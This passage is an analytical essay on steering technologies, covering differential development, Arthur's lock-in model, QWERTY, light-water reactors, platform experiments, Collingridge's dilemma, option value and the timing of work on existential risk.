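In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen doubts that people can reliably sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones, as differential development requires. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely by reducing the damage the Soviet Union could do in return. Vaccines protect people from disease, but an army could also inoculate its own side and then release the disease. Bostrom himself listed superintelligence in 2002 among the technologies to accelerate, because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential development, though he finds it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protection will be essential.

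Sandberg answers that people can sometimes judge well enough, especially when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones long before anyone built them, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. But Sandberg also describes how Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, which American engineers then used for the stealth bomber. Nielsen accepts that flame-retardant building materials are clearly protective, but he worries about new technologies with distant effects, the ones the idea is supposed to help with.

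A related objection is that safety research can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe, for example if interpretability helps companies sell AI models to banks. In the worked example, if advancing the defence by two years also brings the danger forward by one, the world is exposed from 2029 to 2034, and the chance of catastrophe is 22.6% instead of 18.5%. That is still better than doing nothing. If the danger moves forward by the full two years, the gain disappears and any catastrophe may come sooner.

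The size of this effect probably depends on the kind of protection. A safety technology improves the risky product, so it may well attract customers, while a substitute draws them away. Defences that work separately from the danger look safest in this respect. Sandberg's clearest example is quantum-resistant encryption, which doesn't help anyone build a quantum computer.

### The half of the method that slows things down

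Delaying dangerous technologies is half of Bostrom's definition of differential development, although the approach is often treated as an alternative to resistance. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also wanted nations to limit the use of advanced nanotechnology temporarily if it arrived before any defence against it, and to use force, as a last resort, against those that refused. So evidence that changing the order of inventions works isn't necessarily evidence for steering over resisting.

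Sandberg concentrates on acceleration, partly because researchers welcome new funding and fight cuts. His stronger argument is about how many people have to agree. Suppose that 20 laboratories could each release something dangerous, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. There is a 64% chance that at least one goes ahead. If 20 funders each independently have a 5% chance of backing a neglected defence, the chance that at least one does so is also 64%, but in this case the world benefits if even one says yes. This gives an actor with little power a good reason to start with the defence, though one grant may only begin a project that many others have to finish and adopt. Sandberg also expects the approach to fail where one side's gain is the other's loss, for example if money for protective research has to come out of someone else's budget.

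Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. He writes that the locks on a house won't keep out a determined burglar but are still worth having. Likewise, in the worked example, a ban that holds for two years before somebody gets around it lowers the risk by as much as bringing the defence forward by two years.

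## Do early choices fix a technology's path?

Changing the form of a technology, or the order in which inventions arrive, is worth much more if the change lasts. Economists have a theory of when it will, based on increasing returns, where each adoption of a technology makes the next more attractive. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, and engineers get better at building reactors by building them. A small early lead can then grow until almost nobody chooses anything else, which economists call lock-in.

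The economist W. Brian Arthur, then at Stanford, set out the standard model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. With a little arithmetic, we can use the model to estimate how much one early choice matters and for how long.

### Two technologies and a queue

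Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose one technology and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A technology is also worth more to everyone the more people have already adopted it. If n people have adopted it, the next person's payoff is a + rn, where a is what the technology is worth to that person with no other adopters and r is what each earlier adoption adds.

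The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example of this with two technologies, A and B. With no earlier adopters, people who prefer A get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and people who prefer B get the reverse. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. While the two have similar numbers of adopters, everyone chooses the one they prefer. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, its lead adds more than the 2 points by which some people prefer B, so everyone chooses A from then on and the lead keeps growing.

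Lock-in happens when one technology's lead reaches k, the strength of people's preferences divided by what each adoption adds, here 2/0.1 = 20. Before then, the next arrival is equally likely to prefer A or B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability. This is a random walk between barriers at plus k and minus k. The lead eventually reaches one of them, but even someone who knows every payoff can't predict which.

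### What one adoption is worth

Let p(d) be the chance that A wins when its lead is d. The next adoption changes the lead to d + 1 or d − 1 with equal odds, so p(d) is the average of p(d + 1) and p(d − 1). Only a straight line has this property at every point. Since p is 0 at −k and 1 at +k, p(d) = (k + d)/2k.

Suppose k is 10 and the technologies are level, so A has a 50% chance. If a sponsor pays for two extra adoptions of A, A's chance rises to 60%. If A is already 6 ahead, two extra adoptions raise its chance from 80% to 90%, and if it is 6 behind, from 20% to 30%. The two adoptions add 10 percentage points whether the sponsor pays for them at the start or after 500 people have chosen, as long as the market is still open and they don't carry the lead past a barrier, but they add nothing after lock-in.

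Waiting is still risky, because the market may close in the meantime. From a level start, a random walk takes k² steps on average to reach a barrier, which is 100 adoptions here. The market has about a 95% chance of being open after 20 adoptions, 37% after 100, and 11% after 200. Someone who plans today to sponsor two adoptions after the first 100 therefore gains 3.7 points on average instead of 10.

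In markets that stay open longer, each adoption also has less influence. When k is 10, one adoption is worth 5 points and lock-in takes about 100 adoptions. When k is 100, one adoption is worth half a point and lock-in takes about 10,000 adoptions. So a small sponsor can't have both a lot of time and a lot of influence per adoption.

Arthur advised governments with a clear favourite to "tilt" the process towards it at the outset, and thought this especially effective when the favourite was already close to locking in. In the version with equal odds, though, the last two adoptions raise a technology's chance of winning by 10 points, from 90% to 100%, which is the same gain as from any other two.

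Lock-in also changes what a subsidy can do. Suppose A's lead has reached 100 in Puffert's example. Even people who prefer B now get 8 more from A than from B, and people who prefer A get 12 more. A subsidy of 5 for choosing B has no effect on what people choose, but a subsidy of 13 makes everyone choose B and, if it lasts long enough, drives A out. Arthur called this a "razor-edge" for governments that want to keep both technologies in use.

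The same calculation applies to a better rival. In this example it would have to be nearly twice as good as B was at the start to attract even B's natural supporters, so a good enough rival can still overtake the leader. Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* gives Facebook against Myspace and Google against Yahoo and AltaVista as examples of markets with increasing returns. In both, the winner arrived later and overtook a larger competitor.

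All these odds depend on an even split of preferences. If 60% of arrivals prefer A and k is 10, A wins about 98% of the time. Two sponsored adoptions of B then raise B's chance of winning from 1.7% to 3.9%, a gain of about 2 points, compared with 10 when preferences are evenly split. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, gives the general formula. This may be the model's most important limit for people with little power, because they can have large effects only in contests that could go either way.

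The model also doesn't allow people to refuse both technologies, so someone who objects to both can't win. Arthur assumed that people's old equipment wears out and that they must replace it. If some people could go without, an opponent of A who persuaded one of its buyers to buy nothing would shift the lead by one, while persuading the same person to buy B would shift it by two. Steering would then be twice as effective per person persuaded, provided that both kinds of persuasion are equally easy and the opponent prefers B to A.

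### The Pólya urn

A simpler model, the Pólya urn, has different implications for timing. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. On average, each draw leaves red's share of the balls unchanged, so red's expected final share equals its present share.

Adding one red ball at the start makes the count 2 to 1 and raises red's expected final share from 50% to 67%. Adding it when there are 50 of each color makes the count 51 to 50 and raises the expected share only to 50.5%. In the table, the extra adoption goes to A, the extra ball is red, and k is again 10.

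| Count so far | Gain in A's chance of winning, Arthur's model | Gain in red's expected final share, urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5 points | 16.7 points |
| 10 to 10 | 5 points | 2.4 points |
| 50 to 50 | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 55 to 45 | None, A has already locked in | 0.4 points |

"Early" means as early as possible in the urn model, but any time before lock-in in Arthur's model. The urn responds to shares, and each added ball changes the shares less as the urn fills. Arthur's adopters respond to the difference between the technologies' numbers of adopters, which one adoption changes by the same amount at any time. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, an introduction to Arthur's paper, the political scientist Scott Page distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions. Arthur's random walk illustrates the difference well because the fiftieth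 choice can matter as much as the first.

The models also end differently. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to settle at any proportion of the two, so it usually ends up with a mix. Only urns with stronger feedback, in which the leading colour is drawn more often than its share of the balls, end up almost entirely one colour.

Real technologies probably fall somewhere between the two. In nuclear power, the economist Martin Zimmerman found that completing a first plant reduced the cost of later plants by 12%, and completing a second reduced it by another 4%. If the gains from learning shrink that quickly, the first few adoptions matter most, as in the urn. But a company choosing between two kinds of software may care mainly about whether enough other people use each one. In that case, a late push that gets the smaller one over some threshold could be worth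 more than an early one.

### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known historical example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent six years improving an early typewriter and rearranged its keys so that the typebars would jam less often. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873. The machine cost $125 and sold poorly, and at the start of the 1880s the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival makers offered other layouts, including one that put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row because those ten letters are enough to write over 70% of English words.

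QWERTY had only a small lead when touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, but the people who taught touch typing used Remington's QWERTY layout. David gave three reasons why this led to lock-in. A typewriter was of little use without someone who knew its keyboard. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each new machine made QWERTY a better layout to learn. Retraining typists was hard, whereas manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as new mechanisms were removing the jamming problem that had led to the layout.

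David considered QWERTY the wrong standard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which had found that retraining typists on August Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. But in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak.

Liebowitz and Margolis's *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes the Navy study. Fourteen typists trained on the Dvorak layout for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others received more training on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from each typist's first and last scores, and the QWERTY group's from the averages of the first four and last four tests. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who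 held the patent on his layout, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

A 1956 government test had the opposite result. Ten typists who switched to the Dvorak layout trained four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. When they continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, the QWERTY group improved faster.

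That is also a small sample, and the government was asking whether trained typists should switch, which is a different question from David's. If the cost of switching exceeds the benefit, that is a good reason to keep QWERTY, but it is also what we would expect to see under lock-in. Comparing the layouts themselves would require testing beginners. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cited found that Dvorak's advantage was at most 2% to 6%.

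Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that QWERTY had strong competitors. In 1889 Thomas Osborne averaged 142 words a minute over five minutes on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout. They argued that other manufacturers could have trained typists themselves. Puffert replies that they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was taking over, and that they never addressed David's point about independent typing teachers. So nobody has settled whether chance decided the original contest.

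More recently, Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argued that QWERTY was a deliberate and nearly optimal design. On the Remington machine, two letters jammed most easily when their typebars were neighbours. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, letters on neighbouring typebars follow each other only 146 times with QWERTY, but would do so 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Galbraith and Kay also went through about 600 letters and other documents from the inventors' circle and found only a few minor references to keyboard design, which they interpret as a sign that the inventors were protecting a trade secret. The scarcity of references is weak evidence of secrecy, but the count of letter pairs is good evidence that Sholes designed the layout deliberately.

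A good reason for choosing QWERTY in 1873 doesn't explain why people still use it on devices with no typebars. Galbraith and Kay point out that anyone can now change a computer's layout in software, but hardly anyone does. They suggest that QWERTY is still about as good as its rivals, partly because common letter sequences alternate between the hands. That may be right, but most people also learned QWERTY first and would have to retrain to switch, so their continued use of it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

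QWERTY is a strong example of an early choice that persisted, which matters more to people who want to influence a technology than whether the market chose badly. The layout dates from the early 1870s and has survived electric typewriters, computers and phones. But if the best alternative is only a few percent faster, persuading Sholes to use a different layout would have achieved little, even though the change would have lasted 150 years.

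Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, has lasted even longer. Puffert describes how the engineer George Stephenson built early railways with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured wider gauges, but builders matched new lines to the ones they connected to, and over half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge. Stephenson greatly influenced later railways without working out which gauge would suit them, so his case shows that early choices can last, but not that people can use them to steer a technology towards a chosen result.

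### The Navy's reactor

Most of the world's nuclear power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. The economist Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributed their dominance largely to the US Navy, which had adopted light water early for submarines and spent heavily on developing it. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building another 33. When utilities became interested in nuclear power, light water already had a long head start.

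Manufacturers and governments then added to that lead. In 1963 General Electric announced a plant at Oyster Creek at a fixed price, promising electricity for 60% less than the cost the US Atomic Energy Commission had quoted the year before. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965. In Europe, American subsidies covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. European governments took the American orders as proof of a breakthrough, and American utilities in turn felt reassured when Europeans gave up their own gas-cooled designs.

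Much of this confidence rested on little experience. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was supposed to produce 926. Earlier cost estimates hadn't established that light water was cheaper, either. A 1950s review by Theodore Stern put one light-water design at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder reactor at 6.5, and a sodium-graphite reactor at 10.3. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error.

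Cowan reports that experts considered light water inferior to some of the alternatives. Reactors using heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, had a better operating record up to 1987, although the gap was much smaller when he compared averages by country. Still, light water was among the cheapest options in Stern's review, so it might have won without the Navy. It also didn't win everywhere, since Canada developed heavy-water reactors and Britain built gas-cooled ones that were performing very well by the late 1980s.

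The case is mixed evidence about leverage. Early decisions clearly had lasting effects on an industry that barely existed at the time. But the influence belonged to the Navy, which had a military budget and was choosing an engine for submarines, not the best power station. Even the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted more research before anyone built the power plant at Shippingport, was overruled. An outsider's best chance was probably to persuade Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the Navy's reactor programme, but few outsiders could have got a meeting with him.

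The lock-in also applied only to the type of reactor, while nuclear power as a whole still competed with coal, gas and dams. Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market because they eventually become more expensive as they spread, as when the best sites for dams run out. One design can therefore become locked in even while the broader technology still faces competition.

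### Sixty markets in the laboratory

Each historical contest between technologies happened only once, and people can argue indefinitely about which technology was better. In an experiment, researchers can set which one is better and run the contest many times. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan did this with competing platforms, such as rival auction sites, in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009).

Eighty participants played in markets of four, each with two people of one type and two of another, like two buyers and two sellers. Everyone did better on a platform with more people of the opposite type and fewer of their own. In one version, each participant earned 9 points after fees if all four chose the better platform, and 7 if all four chose the other. A contest lasted 15 periods. For the first five, only one platform was available, usually the inferior one, and after that participants chose freely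 in every period.

The inferior platform won none of the researchers' 60 contests. According to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university at the time, the better platform needed four periods to reach 90% of the market when it arrived second and charged a higher fee. When the inferior platform arrived second, some people tried it out of curiosity for two periods and then left. In *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, Peter Klein (2009) took the result as further support for his view that the effect has no economic significance.

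Two Norwegian economists, Heggedal and Helland, then showed how fragile the result was. For *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014), they recruited 108 students and gave 48 of them the original payoffs, using Hossain and Morgan's own software. Nearly all of these markets again settled on the better platform. For the other 60 students, they changed one number in each payoff table. In one table, they raised the reward from 13 to 24 for being the only person of one's type on the inferior platform when both people of the opposite type were there. In the buyer-and-seller example, this person is a lone seller with two customers.

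The change caused coordination to break down. With that table, the better platform's share stayed below 30% in the last ten periods of a contest. Under standard theory, the change shouldn't matter, because nobody can earn that reward once all four people have settled on the same platform, and everyone's best response to what the others do stays the same. The students apparently learned from what had paid well before, and kept returning to the inferior platform because it occasionally gave them a large reward.

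In the new data, people were also less likely to choose the better platform later if the inferior one had started with a monopoly. The difference was 11 percentage points with the changed payoffs and 9 points with the original payoffs, although the evidence for the 9-point difference was weaker.

But the Norwegian failures weren't lock-in either, because the students with the changed payoffs never settled on a platform. In the final contest, they switched platforms 27% of the time from one period to the next, compared with 4% for the other students. The experiment therefore undermines the claim that markets reliably find the better option, but it doesn't show that an early lead would keep them on the worse one.

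Neither experiment tests Arthur's mechanism, as the economist Tom Bozzo (2009) pointed out about the original. In Arthur's model, every adoption adds to a technology's advantage, while in the laboratory a platform's advantage depended only on who was on it in that period. Arthur's adopters arrive in random order, but the laboratory markets always had two people of each type. One platform was also better for everyone if they all chose it, so the experiments lacked the conflict between tastes that makes the outcome of Arthur's model unpredictable.

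The experiments also left out the difficulty of switching. Participants could change platforms in every period for just the access fee, whereas a typist needs weeks of practice to change keyboards and a utility can't exchange the reactor it has just built. Still, the results suggest that a head start alone gives little influence. Someone who wants an early choice to last should probably worry less about being first than about whether people will invest in skills and equipment that only work with that choice.

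In a follow-up, Hossain, Morgan and Dylan Minor studied when platforms can coexist. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012) reports that they designed half of their markets to tip towards one platform and half to support two, but nearly all tipped. Two platforms survived only when each suited a different type of person well enough to outweigh the better platform's advantages. This fits the role of k in Arthur's model, since stronger preferences move the barriers further apart. Dating sites often cater to particular groups, so their market may stay open to new platforms for longer than the market for operating systems.

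### What delay costs

Arthur also gave an example in which everyone has the same preferences and the worse technology still wins. In the numbers Puffert reproduces, A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. Each person in turn chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had adopted it instead.

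Suppose the payoffs rise evenly between those steps. A sponsor who acts at the start has to compensate 20 people for choosing B. The payments start at 6 and fall by 0.3 with each person, for a total of 63, and afterwards people choose B without compensation. A sponsor who waits until 50 people have adopted A has to compensate 37 people, at a total cost of about 207. Waiting more than triples the cost because A has improved in the meantime and B hasn't.

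Liebowitz and Margolis objected that a company owning B would pay the 63 itself, since it could sell below cost to early customers and recover the money later. An outsider who wanted B to win would then often have nothing to add. They accepted that an inferior technology can persist if nobody could have known better, or if changing it would cost more than it was worth. But they doubted that markets often miss worthwhile improvements. Puffert answers that in the cases economists actually discuss, people usually couldn't foresee the later payoffs, and a market may lock in before anyone learns them.

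Both sides have a point, and together they suggest that a small subsidy from outside is more likely to change the result when a technology's owner has little incentive to promote it, or when nobody owns it. Owners have every reason to promote a technology if customers will pay for its advantages, but much less reason if the benefits go to other people, as with cleaner air or a lower risk of accidents. The sponsor still has as much trouble as anyone else foreseeing which technology will turn out better.

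Clean energy is the standard case. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the best policy is to start redirecting research toward clean energy immediately if it is a close enough substitute for dirty energy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dirty technology is twice as productive as clean and that whichever one scientists work on improves by 2% a year. If they all switch to clean technology today, it catches up in 35 years. If they work on dirty technology for ten more years first, it becomes 2.4 times as productive as clean and catching up takes another 45 years, so the ten-year delay postpones catching up by 20 years.

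Acemoglu and colleagues also modeled two groups of countries and found that regulation in the richer North alone may be enough to prevent an environmental disaster, again if the two inputs are close substitutes. That makes steering more practical than it would be if every government had to agree, but the North in the model is still a very large actor.

Field evidence supports at least part of this mechanism. In their review, *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, Dechezleprêtre and Hémous find ample evidence that innovation responds to economic incentives such as higher fuel prices. The review builds partly on their study of car industry patents with Philippe Aghion and others. In that study, firms facing higher fuel prices invented more clean technology, such as electric and hybrid engines, and less gasoline engine technology. Firms also tended to keep inventing whichever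 kind they had invented before.

These results support early action, because each dirty invention makes the next one more likely. They also count against the idea that it is ever too late to act. Arthur dated gasoline's decisive lead over steam in American cars to between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline models were temporarily better than steam cars. About a century later, fuel prices could still change what carmakers invented, though by then it took higher prices across whole countries.

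## How early is too early?

Gasoline cars began to outsell steam cars in the United States in the first years of the 1900s, long before anyone knew what hundreds of millions of gasoline cars would do to the air. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, examined this problem in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can change a technology but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes Collingridge's conclusion that by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

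Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the harm from lead in gasoline. More research at the time might not have helped much. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life.

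A technology can also have more than one deadline. In 1908, it was already late to choose between steam and gasoline cars, but early to decide whether to add lead to gasoline, which fuel companies didn't start doing until the 1920s.

This dilemma is the main challenge to the premise that an actor can tell in time which direction is better. Taken literally, it means no one can ever steer a technology. But Croy points out that most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and complete rigidity. In 1990, for instance, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of gasoline cars. If knowledge grows and influence fades gradually, the best time to act should fall somewhere between the two extremes.

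### The best date to act

A simple model with invented numbers shows what that time depends on. An actor has to choose one of two directions and can push once. A push in the right direction does as much good as a push in the wrong direction does harm. Two things change while the actor waits:

- Leverage falls as e^(-at), where t is the number of years and a is the rate at which leverage fades.
- The chance of choosing the right direction rises from one half towards one, as 1 − ½e^(-bt), where b is the rate at which people learn.

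The net value of acting at time t is the leverage multiplied by the difference between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong, or e^(-at)(1 − e^(-bt)). It is zero at the start, because a guess does harm as often as good, and close to zero much later, because little leverage remains. It peaks at t = (1/b) ln(1 + b/a), after which waiting loses more in leverage than it gains in knowledge.

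If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2 per year, the best time to act is about 5.5 years from the start. By then the actor has lost 42% of the original leverage but has an 83% chance of choosing correctly. Acting after one year, which is four and a half years too early, loses 57% of the achievable value, while acting four and a half years too late loses only 17%.

| Case | a | b | Best date | Leverage left | Chance of being right | Net value |
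|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.5 years | 58% | 83% | 0.38 |
| Leverage fades twice as fast | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.5 years | 50% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Leverage fades three times as fast | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 years | 46% | 70% | 0.19 |
| Fading and learning both twice as fast | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.7 years | 58% | 83% | 0.38 |

When a technology moves faster, the actor has to decide sooner and on weaker evidence. If leverage fades three times as fast, even a perfectly timed push achieves less than half as much. But speed does no harm here if people learn proportionally faster, as in the last row, because the best achievable value depends only on the ratio of b to a. Halving the rate at which leverage fades therefore raises that value from 0.38 to 0.53, and so does doubling the rate of learning. Someone who wants to steer the technology may thus have good reason to welcome people who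 are slowing it down.

The best date to act also depends on what the actor already knows. In the starting case, the rule is to act once the chance of being right reaches 83%, so an actor who is that confident on the first day shouldn't wait.

The harm a mistake would do matters at least as much. If a push in the wrong direction is harmless, the best date to act in the starting case moves from 5.5 years to about 2. If leverage also fades at least as fast as people learn, it is best to act immediately. So a charity whose worst outcome is a useless grant can reasonably act much earlier than a legislature that might impose a harmful standard.

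The smooth curve is a simplification. With barriers like those in Arthur's model, an actor may keep full leverage for years and then lose all of it at once, so being late is more dangerous than it looks from these figures.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge wouldn't have accepted this model, because he thought people deciding about a new technology can't put probabilities on its consequences. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and undoing it costs little.

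Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) describes what this means in practice. A system of many small units is easier to correct than a system of a few very large ones. When nobody knows what it would cost to fix a mistake, options with low fixed costs are safer. Governments should keep several technologies available and avoid subsidising a favourite. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He examined them in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise buildings, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

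Following Collingridge's advice differs from picking a design early. A government choosing between light-water and heavy-water reactors in 1955 needed to know which would turn out better. To follow Collingridge, it needed to know only how long each plant would take to build and how much money it would lose by closing one. It could then have favoured smaller plants and kept both types going.

Collingridge's remedy of keeping decisions easy to reverse also conflicts with the hope that early changes will persist. If the people who made a decision can easily reverse it, their opponents usually can too. People who follow Collingridge may still want to preserve the ability to change course.

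That ability costs money. Suppose a country can build one large power plant for $10 billion or a series of small ones for $12 billion, and either would bring $15 billion in benefits. If the technology turns out to be a mistake, it brings no benefits. The country discovers this only after finishing the large plant, but after building just a quarter of the small ones, so it loses either $10 billion or $3 billion. The small plants are the better choice if the chance of a mistake is above about 22%. (Above 50%, neither is worth building.)

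Croy's main objection is that somebody has to estimate that chance. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution, so nobody could have judged how much flexibility to pay for. The mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial, and flexibility may not be worth the delay when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. These are good objections to making every technology easy to correct. But in the power plant example, the country needs to know only whether the risk is above or below 22%, which is much less than it would need to know to pick the best technology. Croy makes a more modest proposal than Collingridge, which is that when people know very little, they should develop a varied set of options and make sure some are easy to correct.

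Learning can also go wrong. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow and build extra power stations just in case. Consumers then grow used to the plentiful supply and consume more, so the forecast appears correct. In another case, research by Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, became the basis for an incorrect safety threshold. When one expert dominates a field, people may learn much more slowly than the years of experience would suggest.

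### The value of waiting

Economists have a more precise argument for keeping options open. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. Their concept of quasi-option value is the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible step. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with the decision whether to clear a forest for farming.

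Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cleared land would earn $50 million in each of two periods. The standing forest is worth $10 million in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth $150 million, if its plants turn out to contain valuable genetic information, or $10 million, if they don't. Clearing it now earns $100 million, while committing to preserve it for both periods is worth $90 million on average. The owner can also wait one period, find out what the forest is worth, and clear it only if the plants aren't valuable. Waiting is worth $10 million in the first period plus the average of $150 million and $50 million in the second, or $110 million in total. That is $10 million more than clearing now, the better of the two commitments.

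Irreversibility doesn't always justify waiting. If farming earned $70 million a period, clearing the forest now would be worth $140 million and waiting only $120 million. Waiting is also pointless if the owner won't learn anything in the meantime. Fisher (1997) made the same point about companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, and showed that their option to postpone an investment is mathematically equivalent to the option to leave a forest standing.

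Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. This strengthens the case for some development, though how much depends on how quickly development produces the information. They thought that environmental research could usually proceed without development, since biologists can study a forest's plants while it is still standing. Technologies are often harder to study before they are widely used. For example, a small trial of electric cars can reveal a good deal about batteries but much less about how cities change when everyone has an electric car.

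Delay can also have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that postponing climate policy avoids unrecoverable spending but allows warming that nobody can undo. Researchers have rarely measured the value of waiting, and their results vary. In a study of Costa Rican forests summarised by the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that the value of waiting mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to learn for another year accounted for more than 75% of what people would pay on average.

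If a technology is about to pass a point of no return, option value favours resisting it, at least for a while, over choosing its direction early, because a temporary ban can keep the choice of direction open. But this applies only to actors who can hold the technology back. An actor with little power can usually delay only its own efforts, so if others go ahead anyway, it loses the choice while it waits for better information.

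### When to spend the effort

In 2014 Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, considered when people should do such work. The main reason to wait was what Ord called nearsightedness, which means that a distant threat is hard to see clearly. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe and then find that another part of AI mattered more, that regulation would have been more useful, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord gave four reasons to start earlier:

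- Course setting means redirecting an effort that is heading the wrong way, which helps more the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement includes education, political influence and making an organisation less likely to collapse. People who do it early can use the benefits for longer.
- Growth means using work now to get more work later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought that one early hour of recruiting might well produce a hundred hours later.
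- Serial depth matters when stages have to follow one another, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this one, since examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Ord thought it plausible that specific research could have less than a tenth as much expected value if done early rather than later, and that early work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. If both figures are relative to specific research done later, an hour of recruiting today could be worth a hundred times as much as an hour on the wrong technical problem. These are rough guesses, but even if the factors were much smaller, the choice of work would matter as much as its timing.

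Course setting mainly means setting the direction of the people trying to reduce the risk, not of the technology, so the essay supports steering a technology early less than its vocabulary might suggest. Ord mostly recommends preparing early and intervening later, with some early research to find out whether a risk is credible and to attract other researchers. Course setting also depends on foresight, because a movement can choose the wrong course as easily as an individual can. Money and political influence are safer in this respect because people can redirect them when they know more.

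The essay's dates for AI are now out of date. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. That seemed to leave 25 to 35 years, so he recommended more emphasis on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and more on specific research after that. Someone who strictly followed this schedule would have turned to specific research in about 2024, only two or three years before the earliest date Amodei later gave for a "country of geniuses". Growth also takes time. A movement that grows by 20% a year takes about 25 years to become a hundred times larger, but grows by only 73% in three years.

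In a postscript, Ord gives a reason to hedge against the danger coming sooner than expected, and credits it to Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher at Oxford. If the danger comes early, people will have done less work on it by then, so each extra piece of work will matter more. Suppose a 1% increase in total work always reduces the risk by the same amount. An extra person-year of work then helps 100 times as much if the danger arrives after 100 person-years of work as after 10,000. An actor who doesn't know how much time is left should therefore do some direct work earlier than the most likely date would suggest.

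### How far ahead have people steered?

In the best-date model, people eventually learn which direction is right, but history offers little evidence that they can do so decades in advance. Karnofsky and others looked for cases in which people successfully anticipated and influenced a particular development more than 10 to 20 years away. He acknowledges in Cold Takes that clear examples are lacking and that there may be none at all. His possible exceptions include early action on the ozone layer and on the spread of nuclear weapons.

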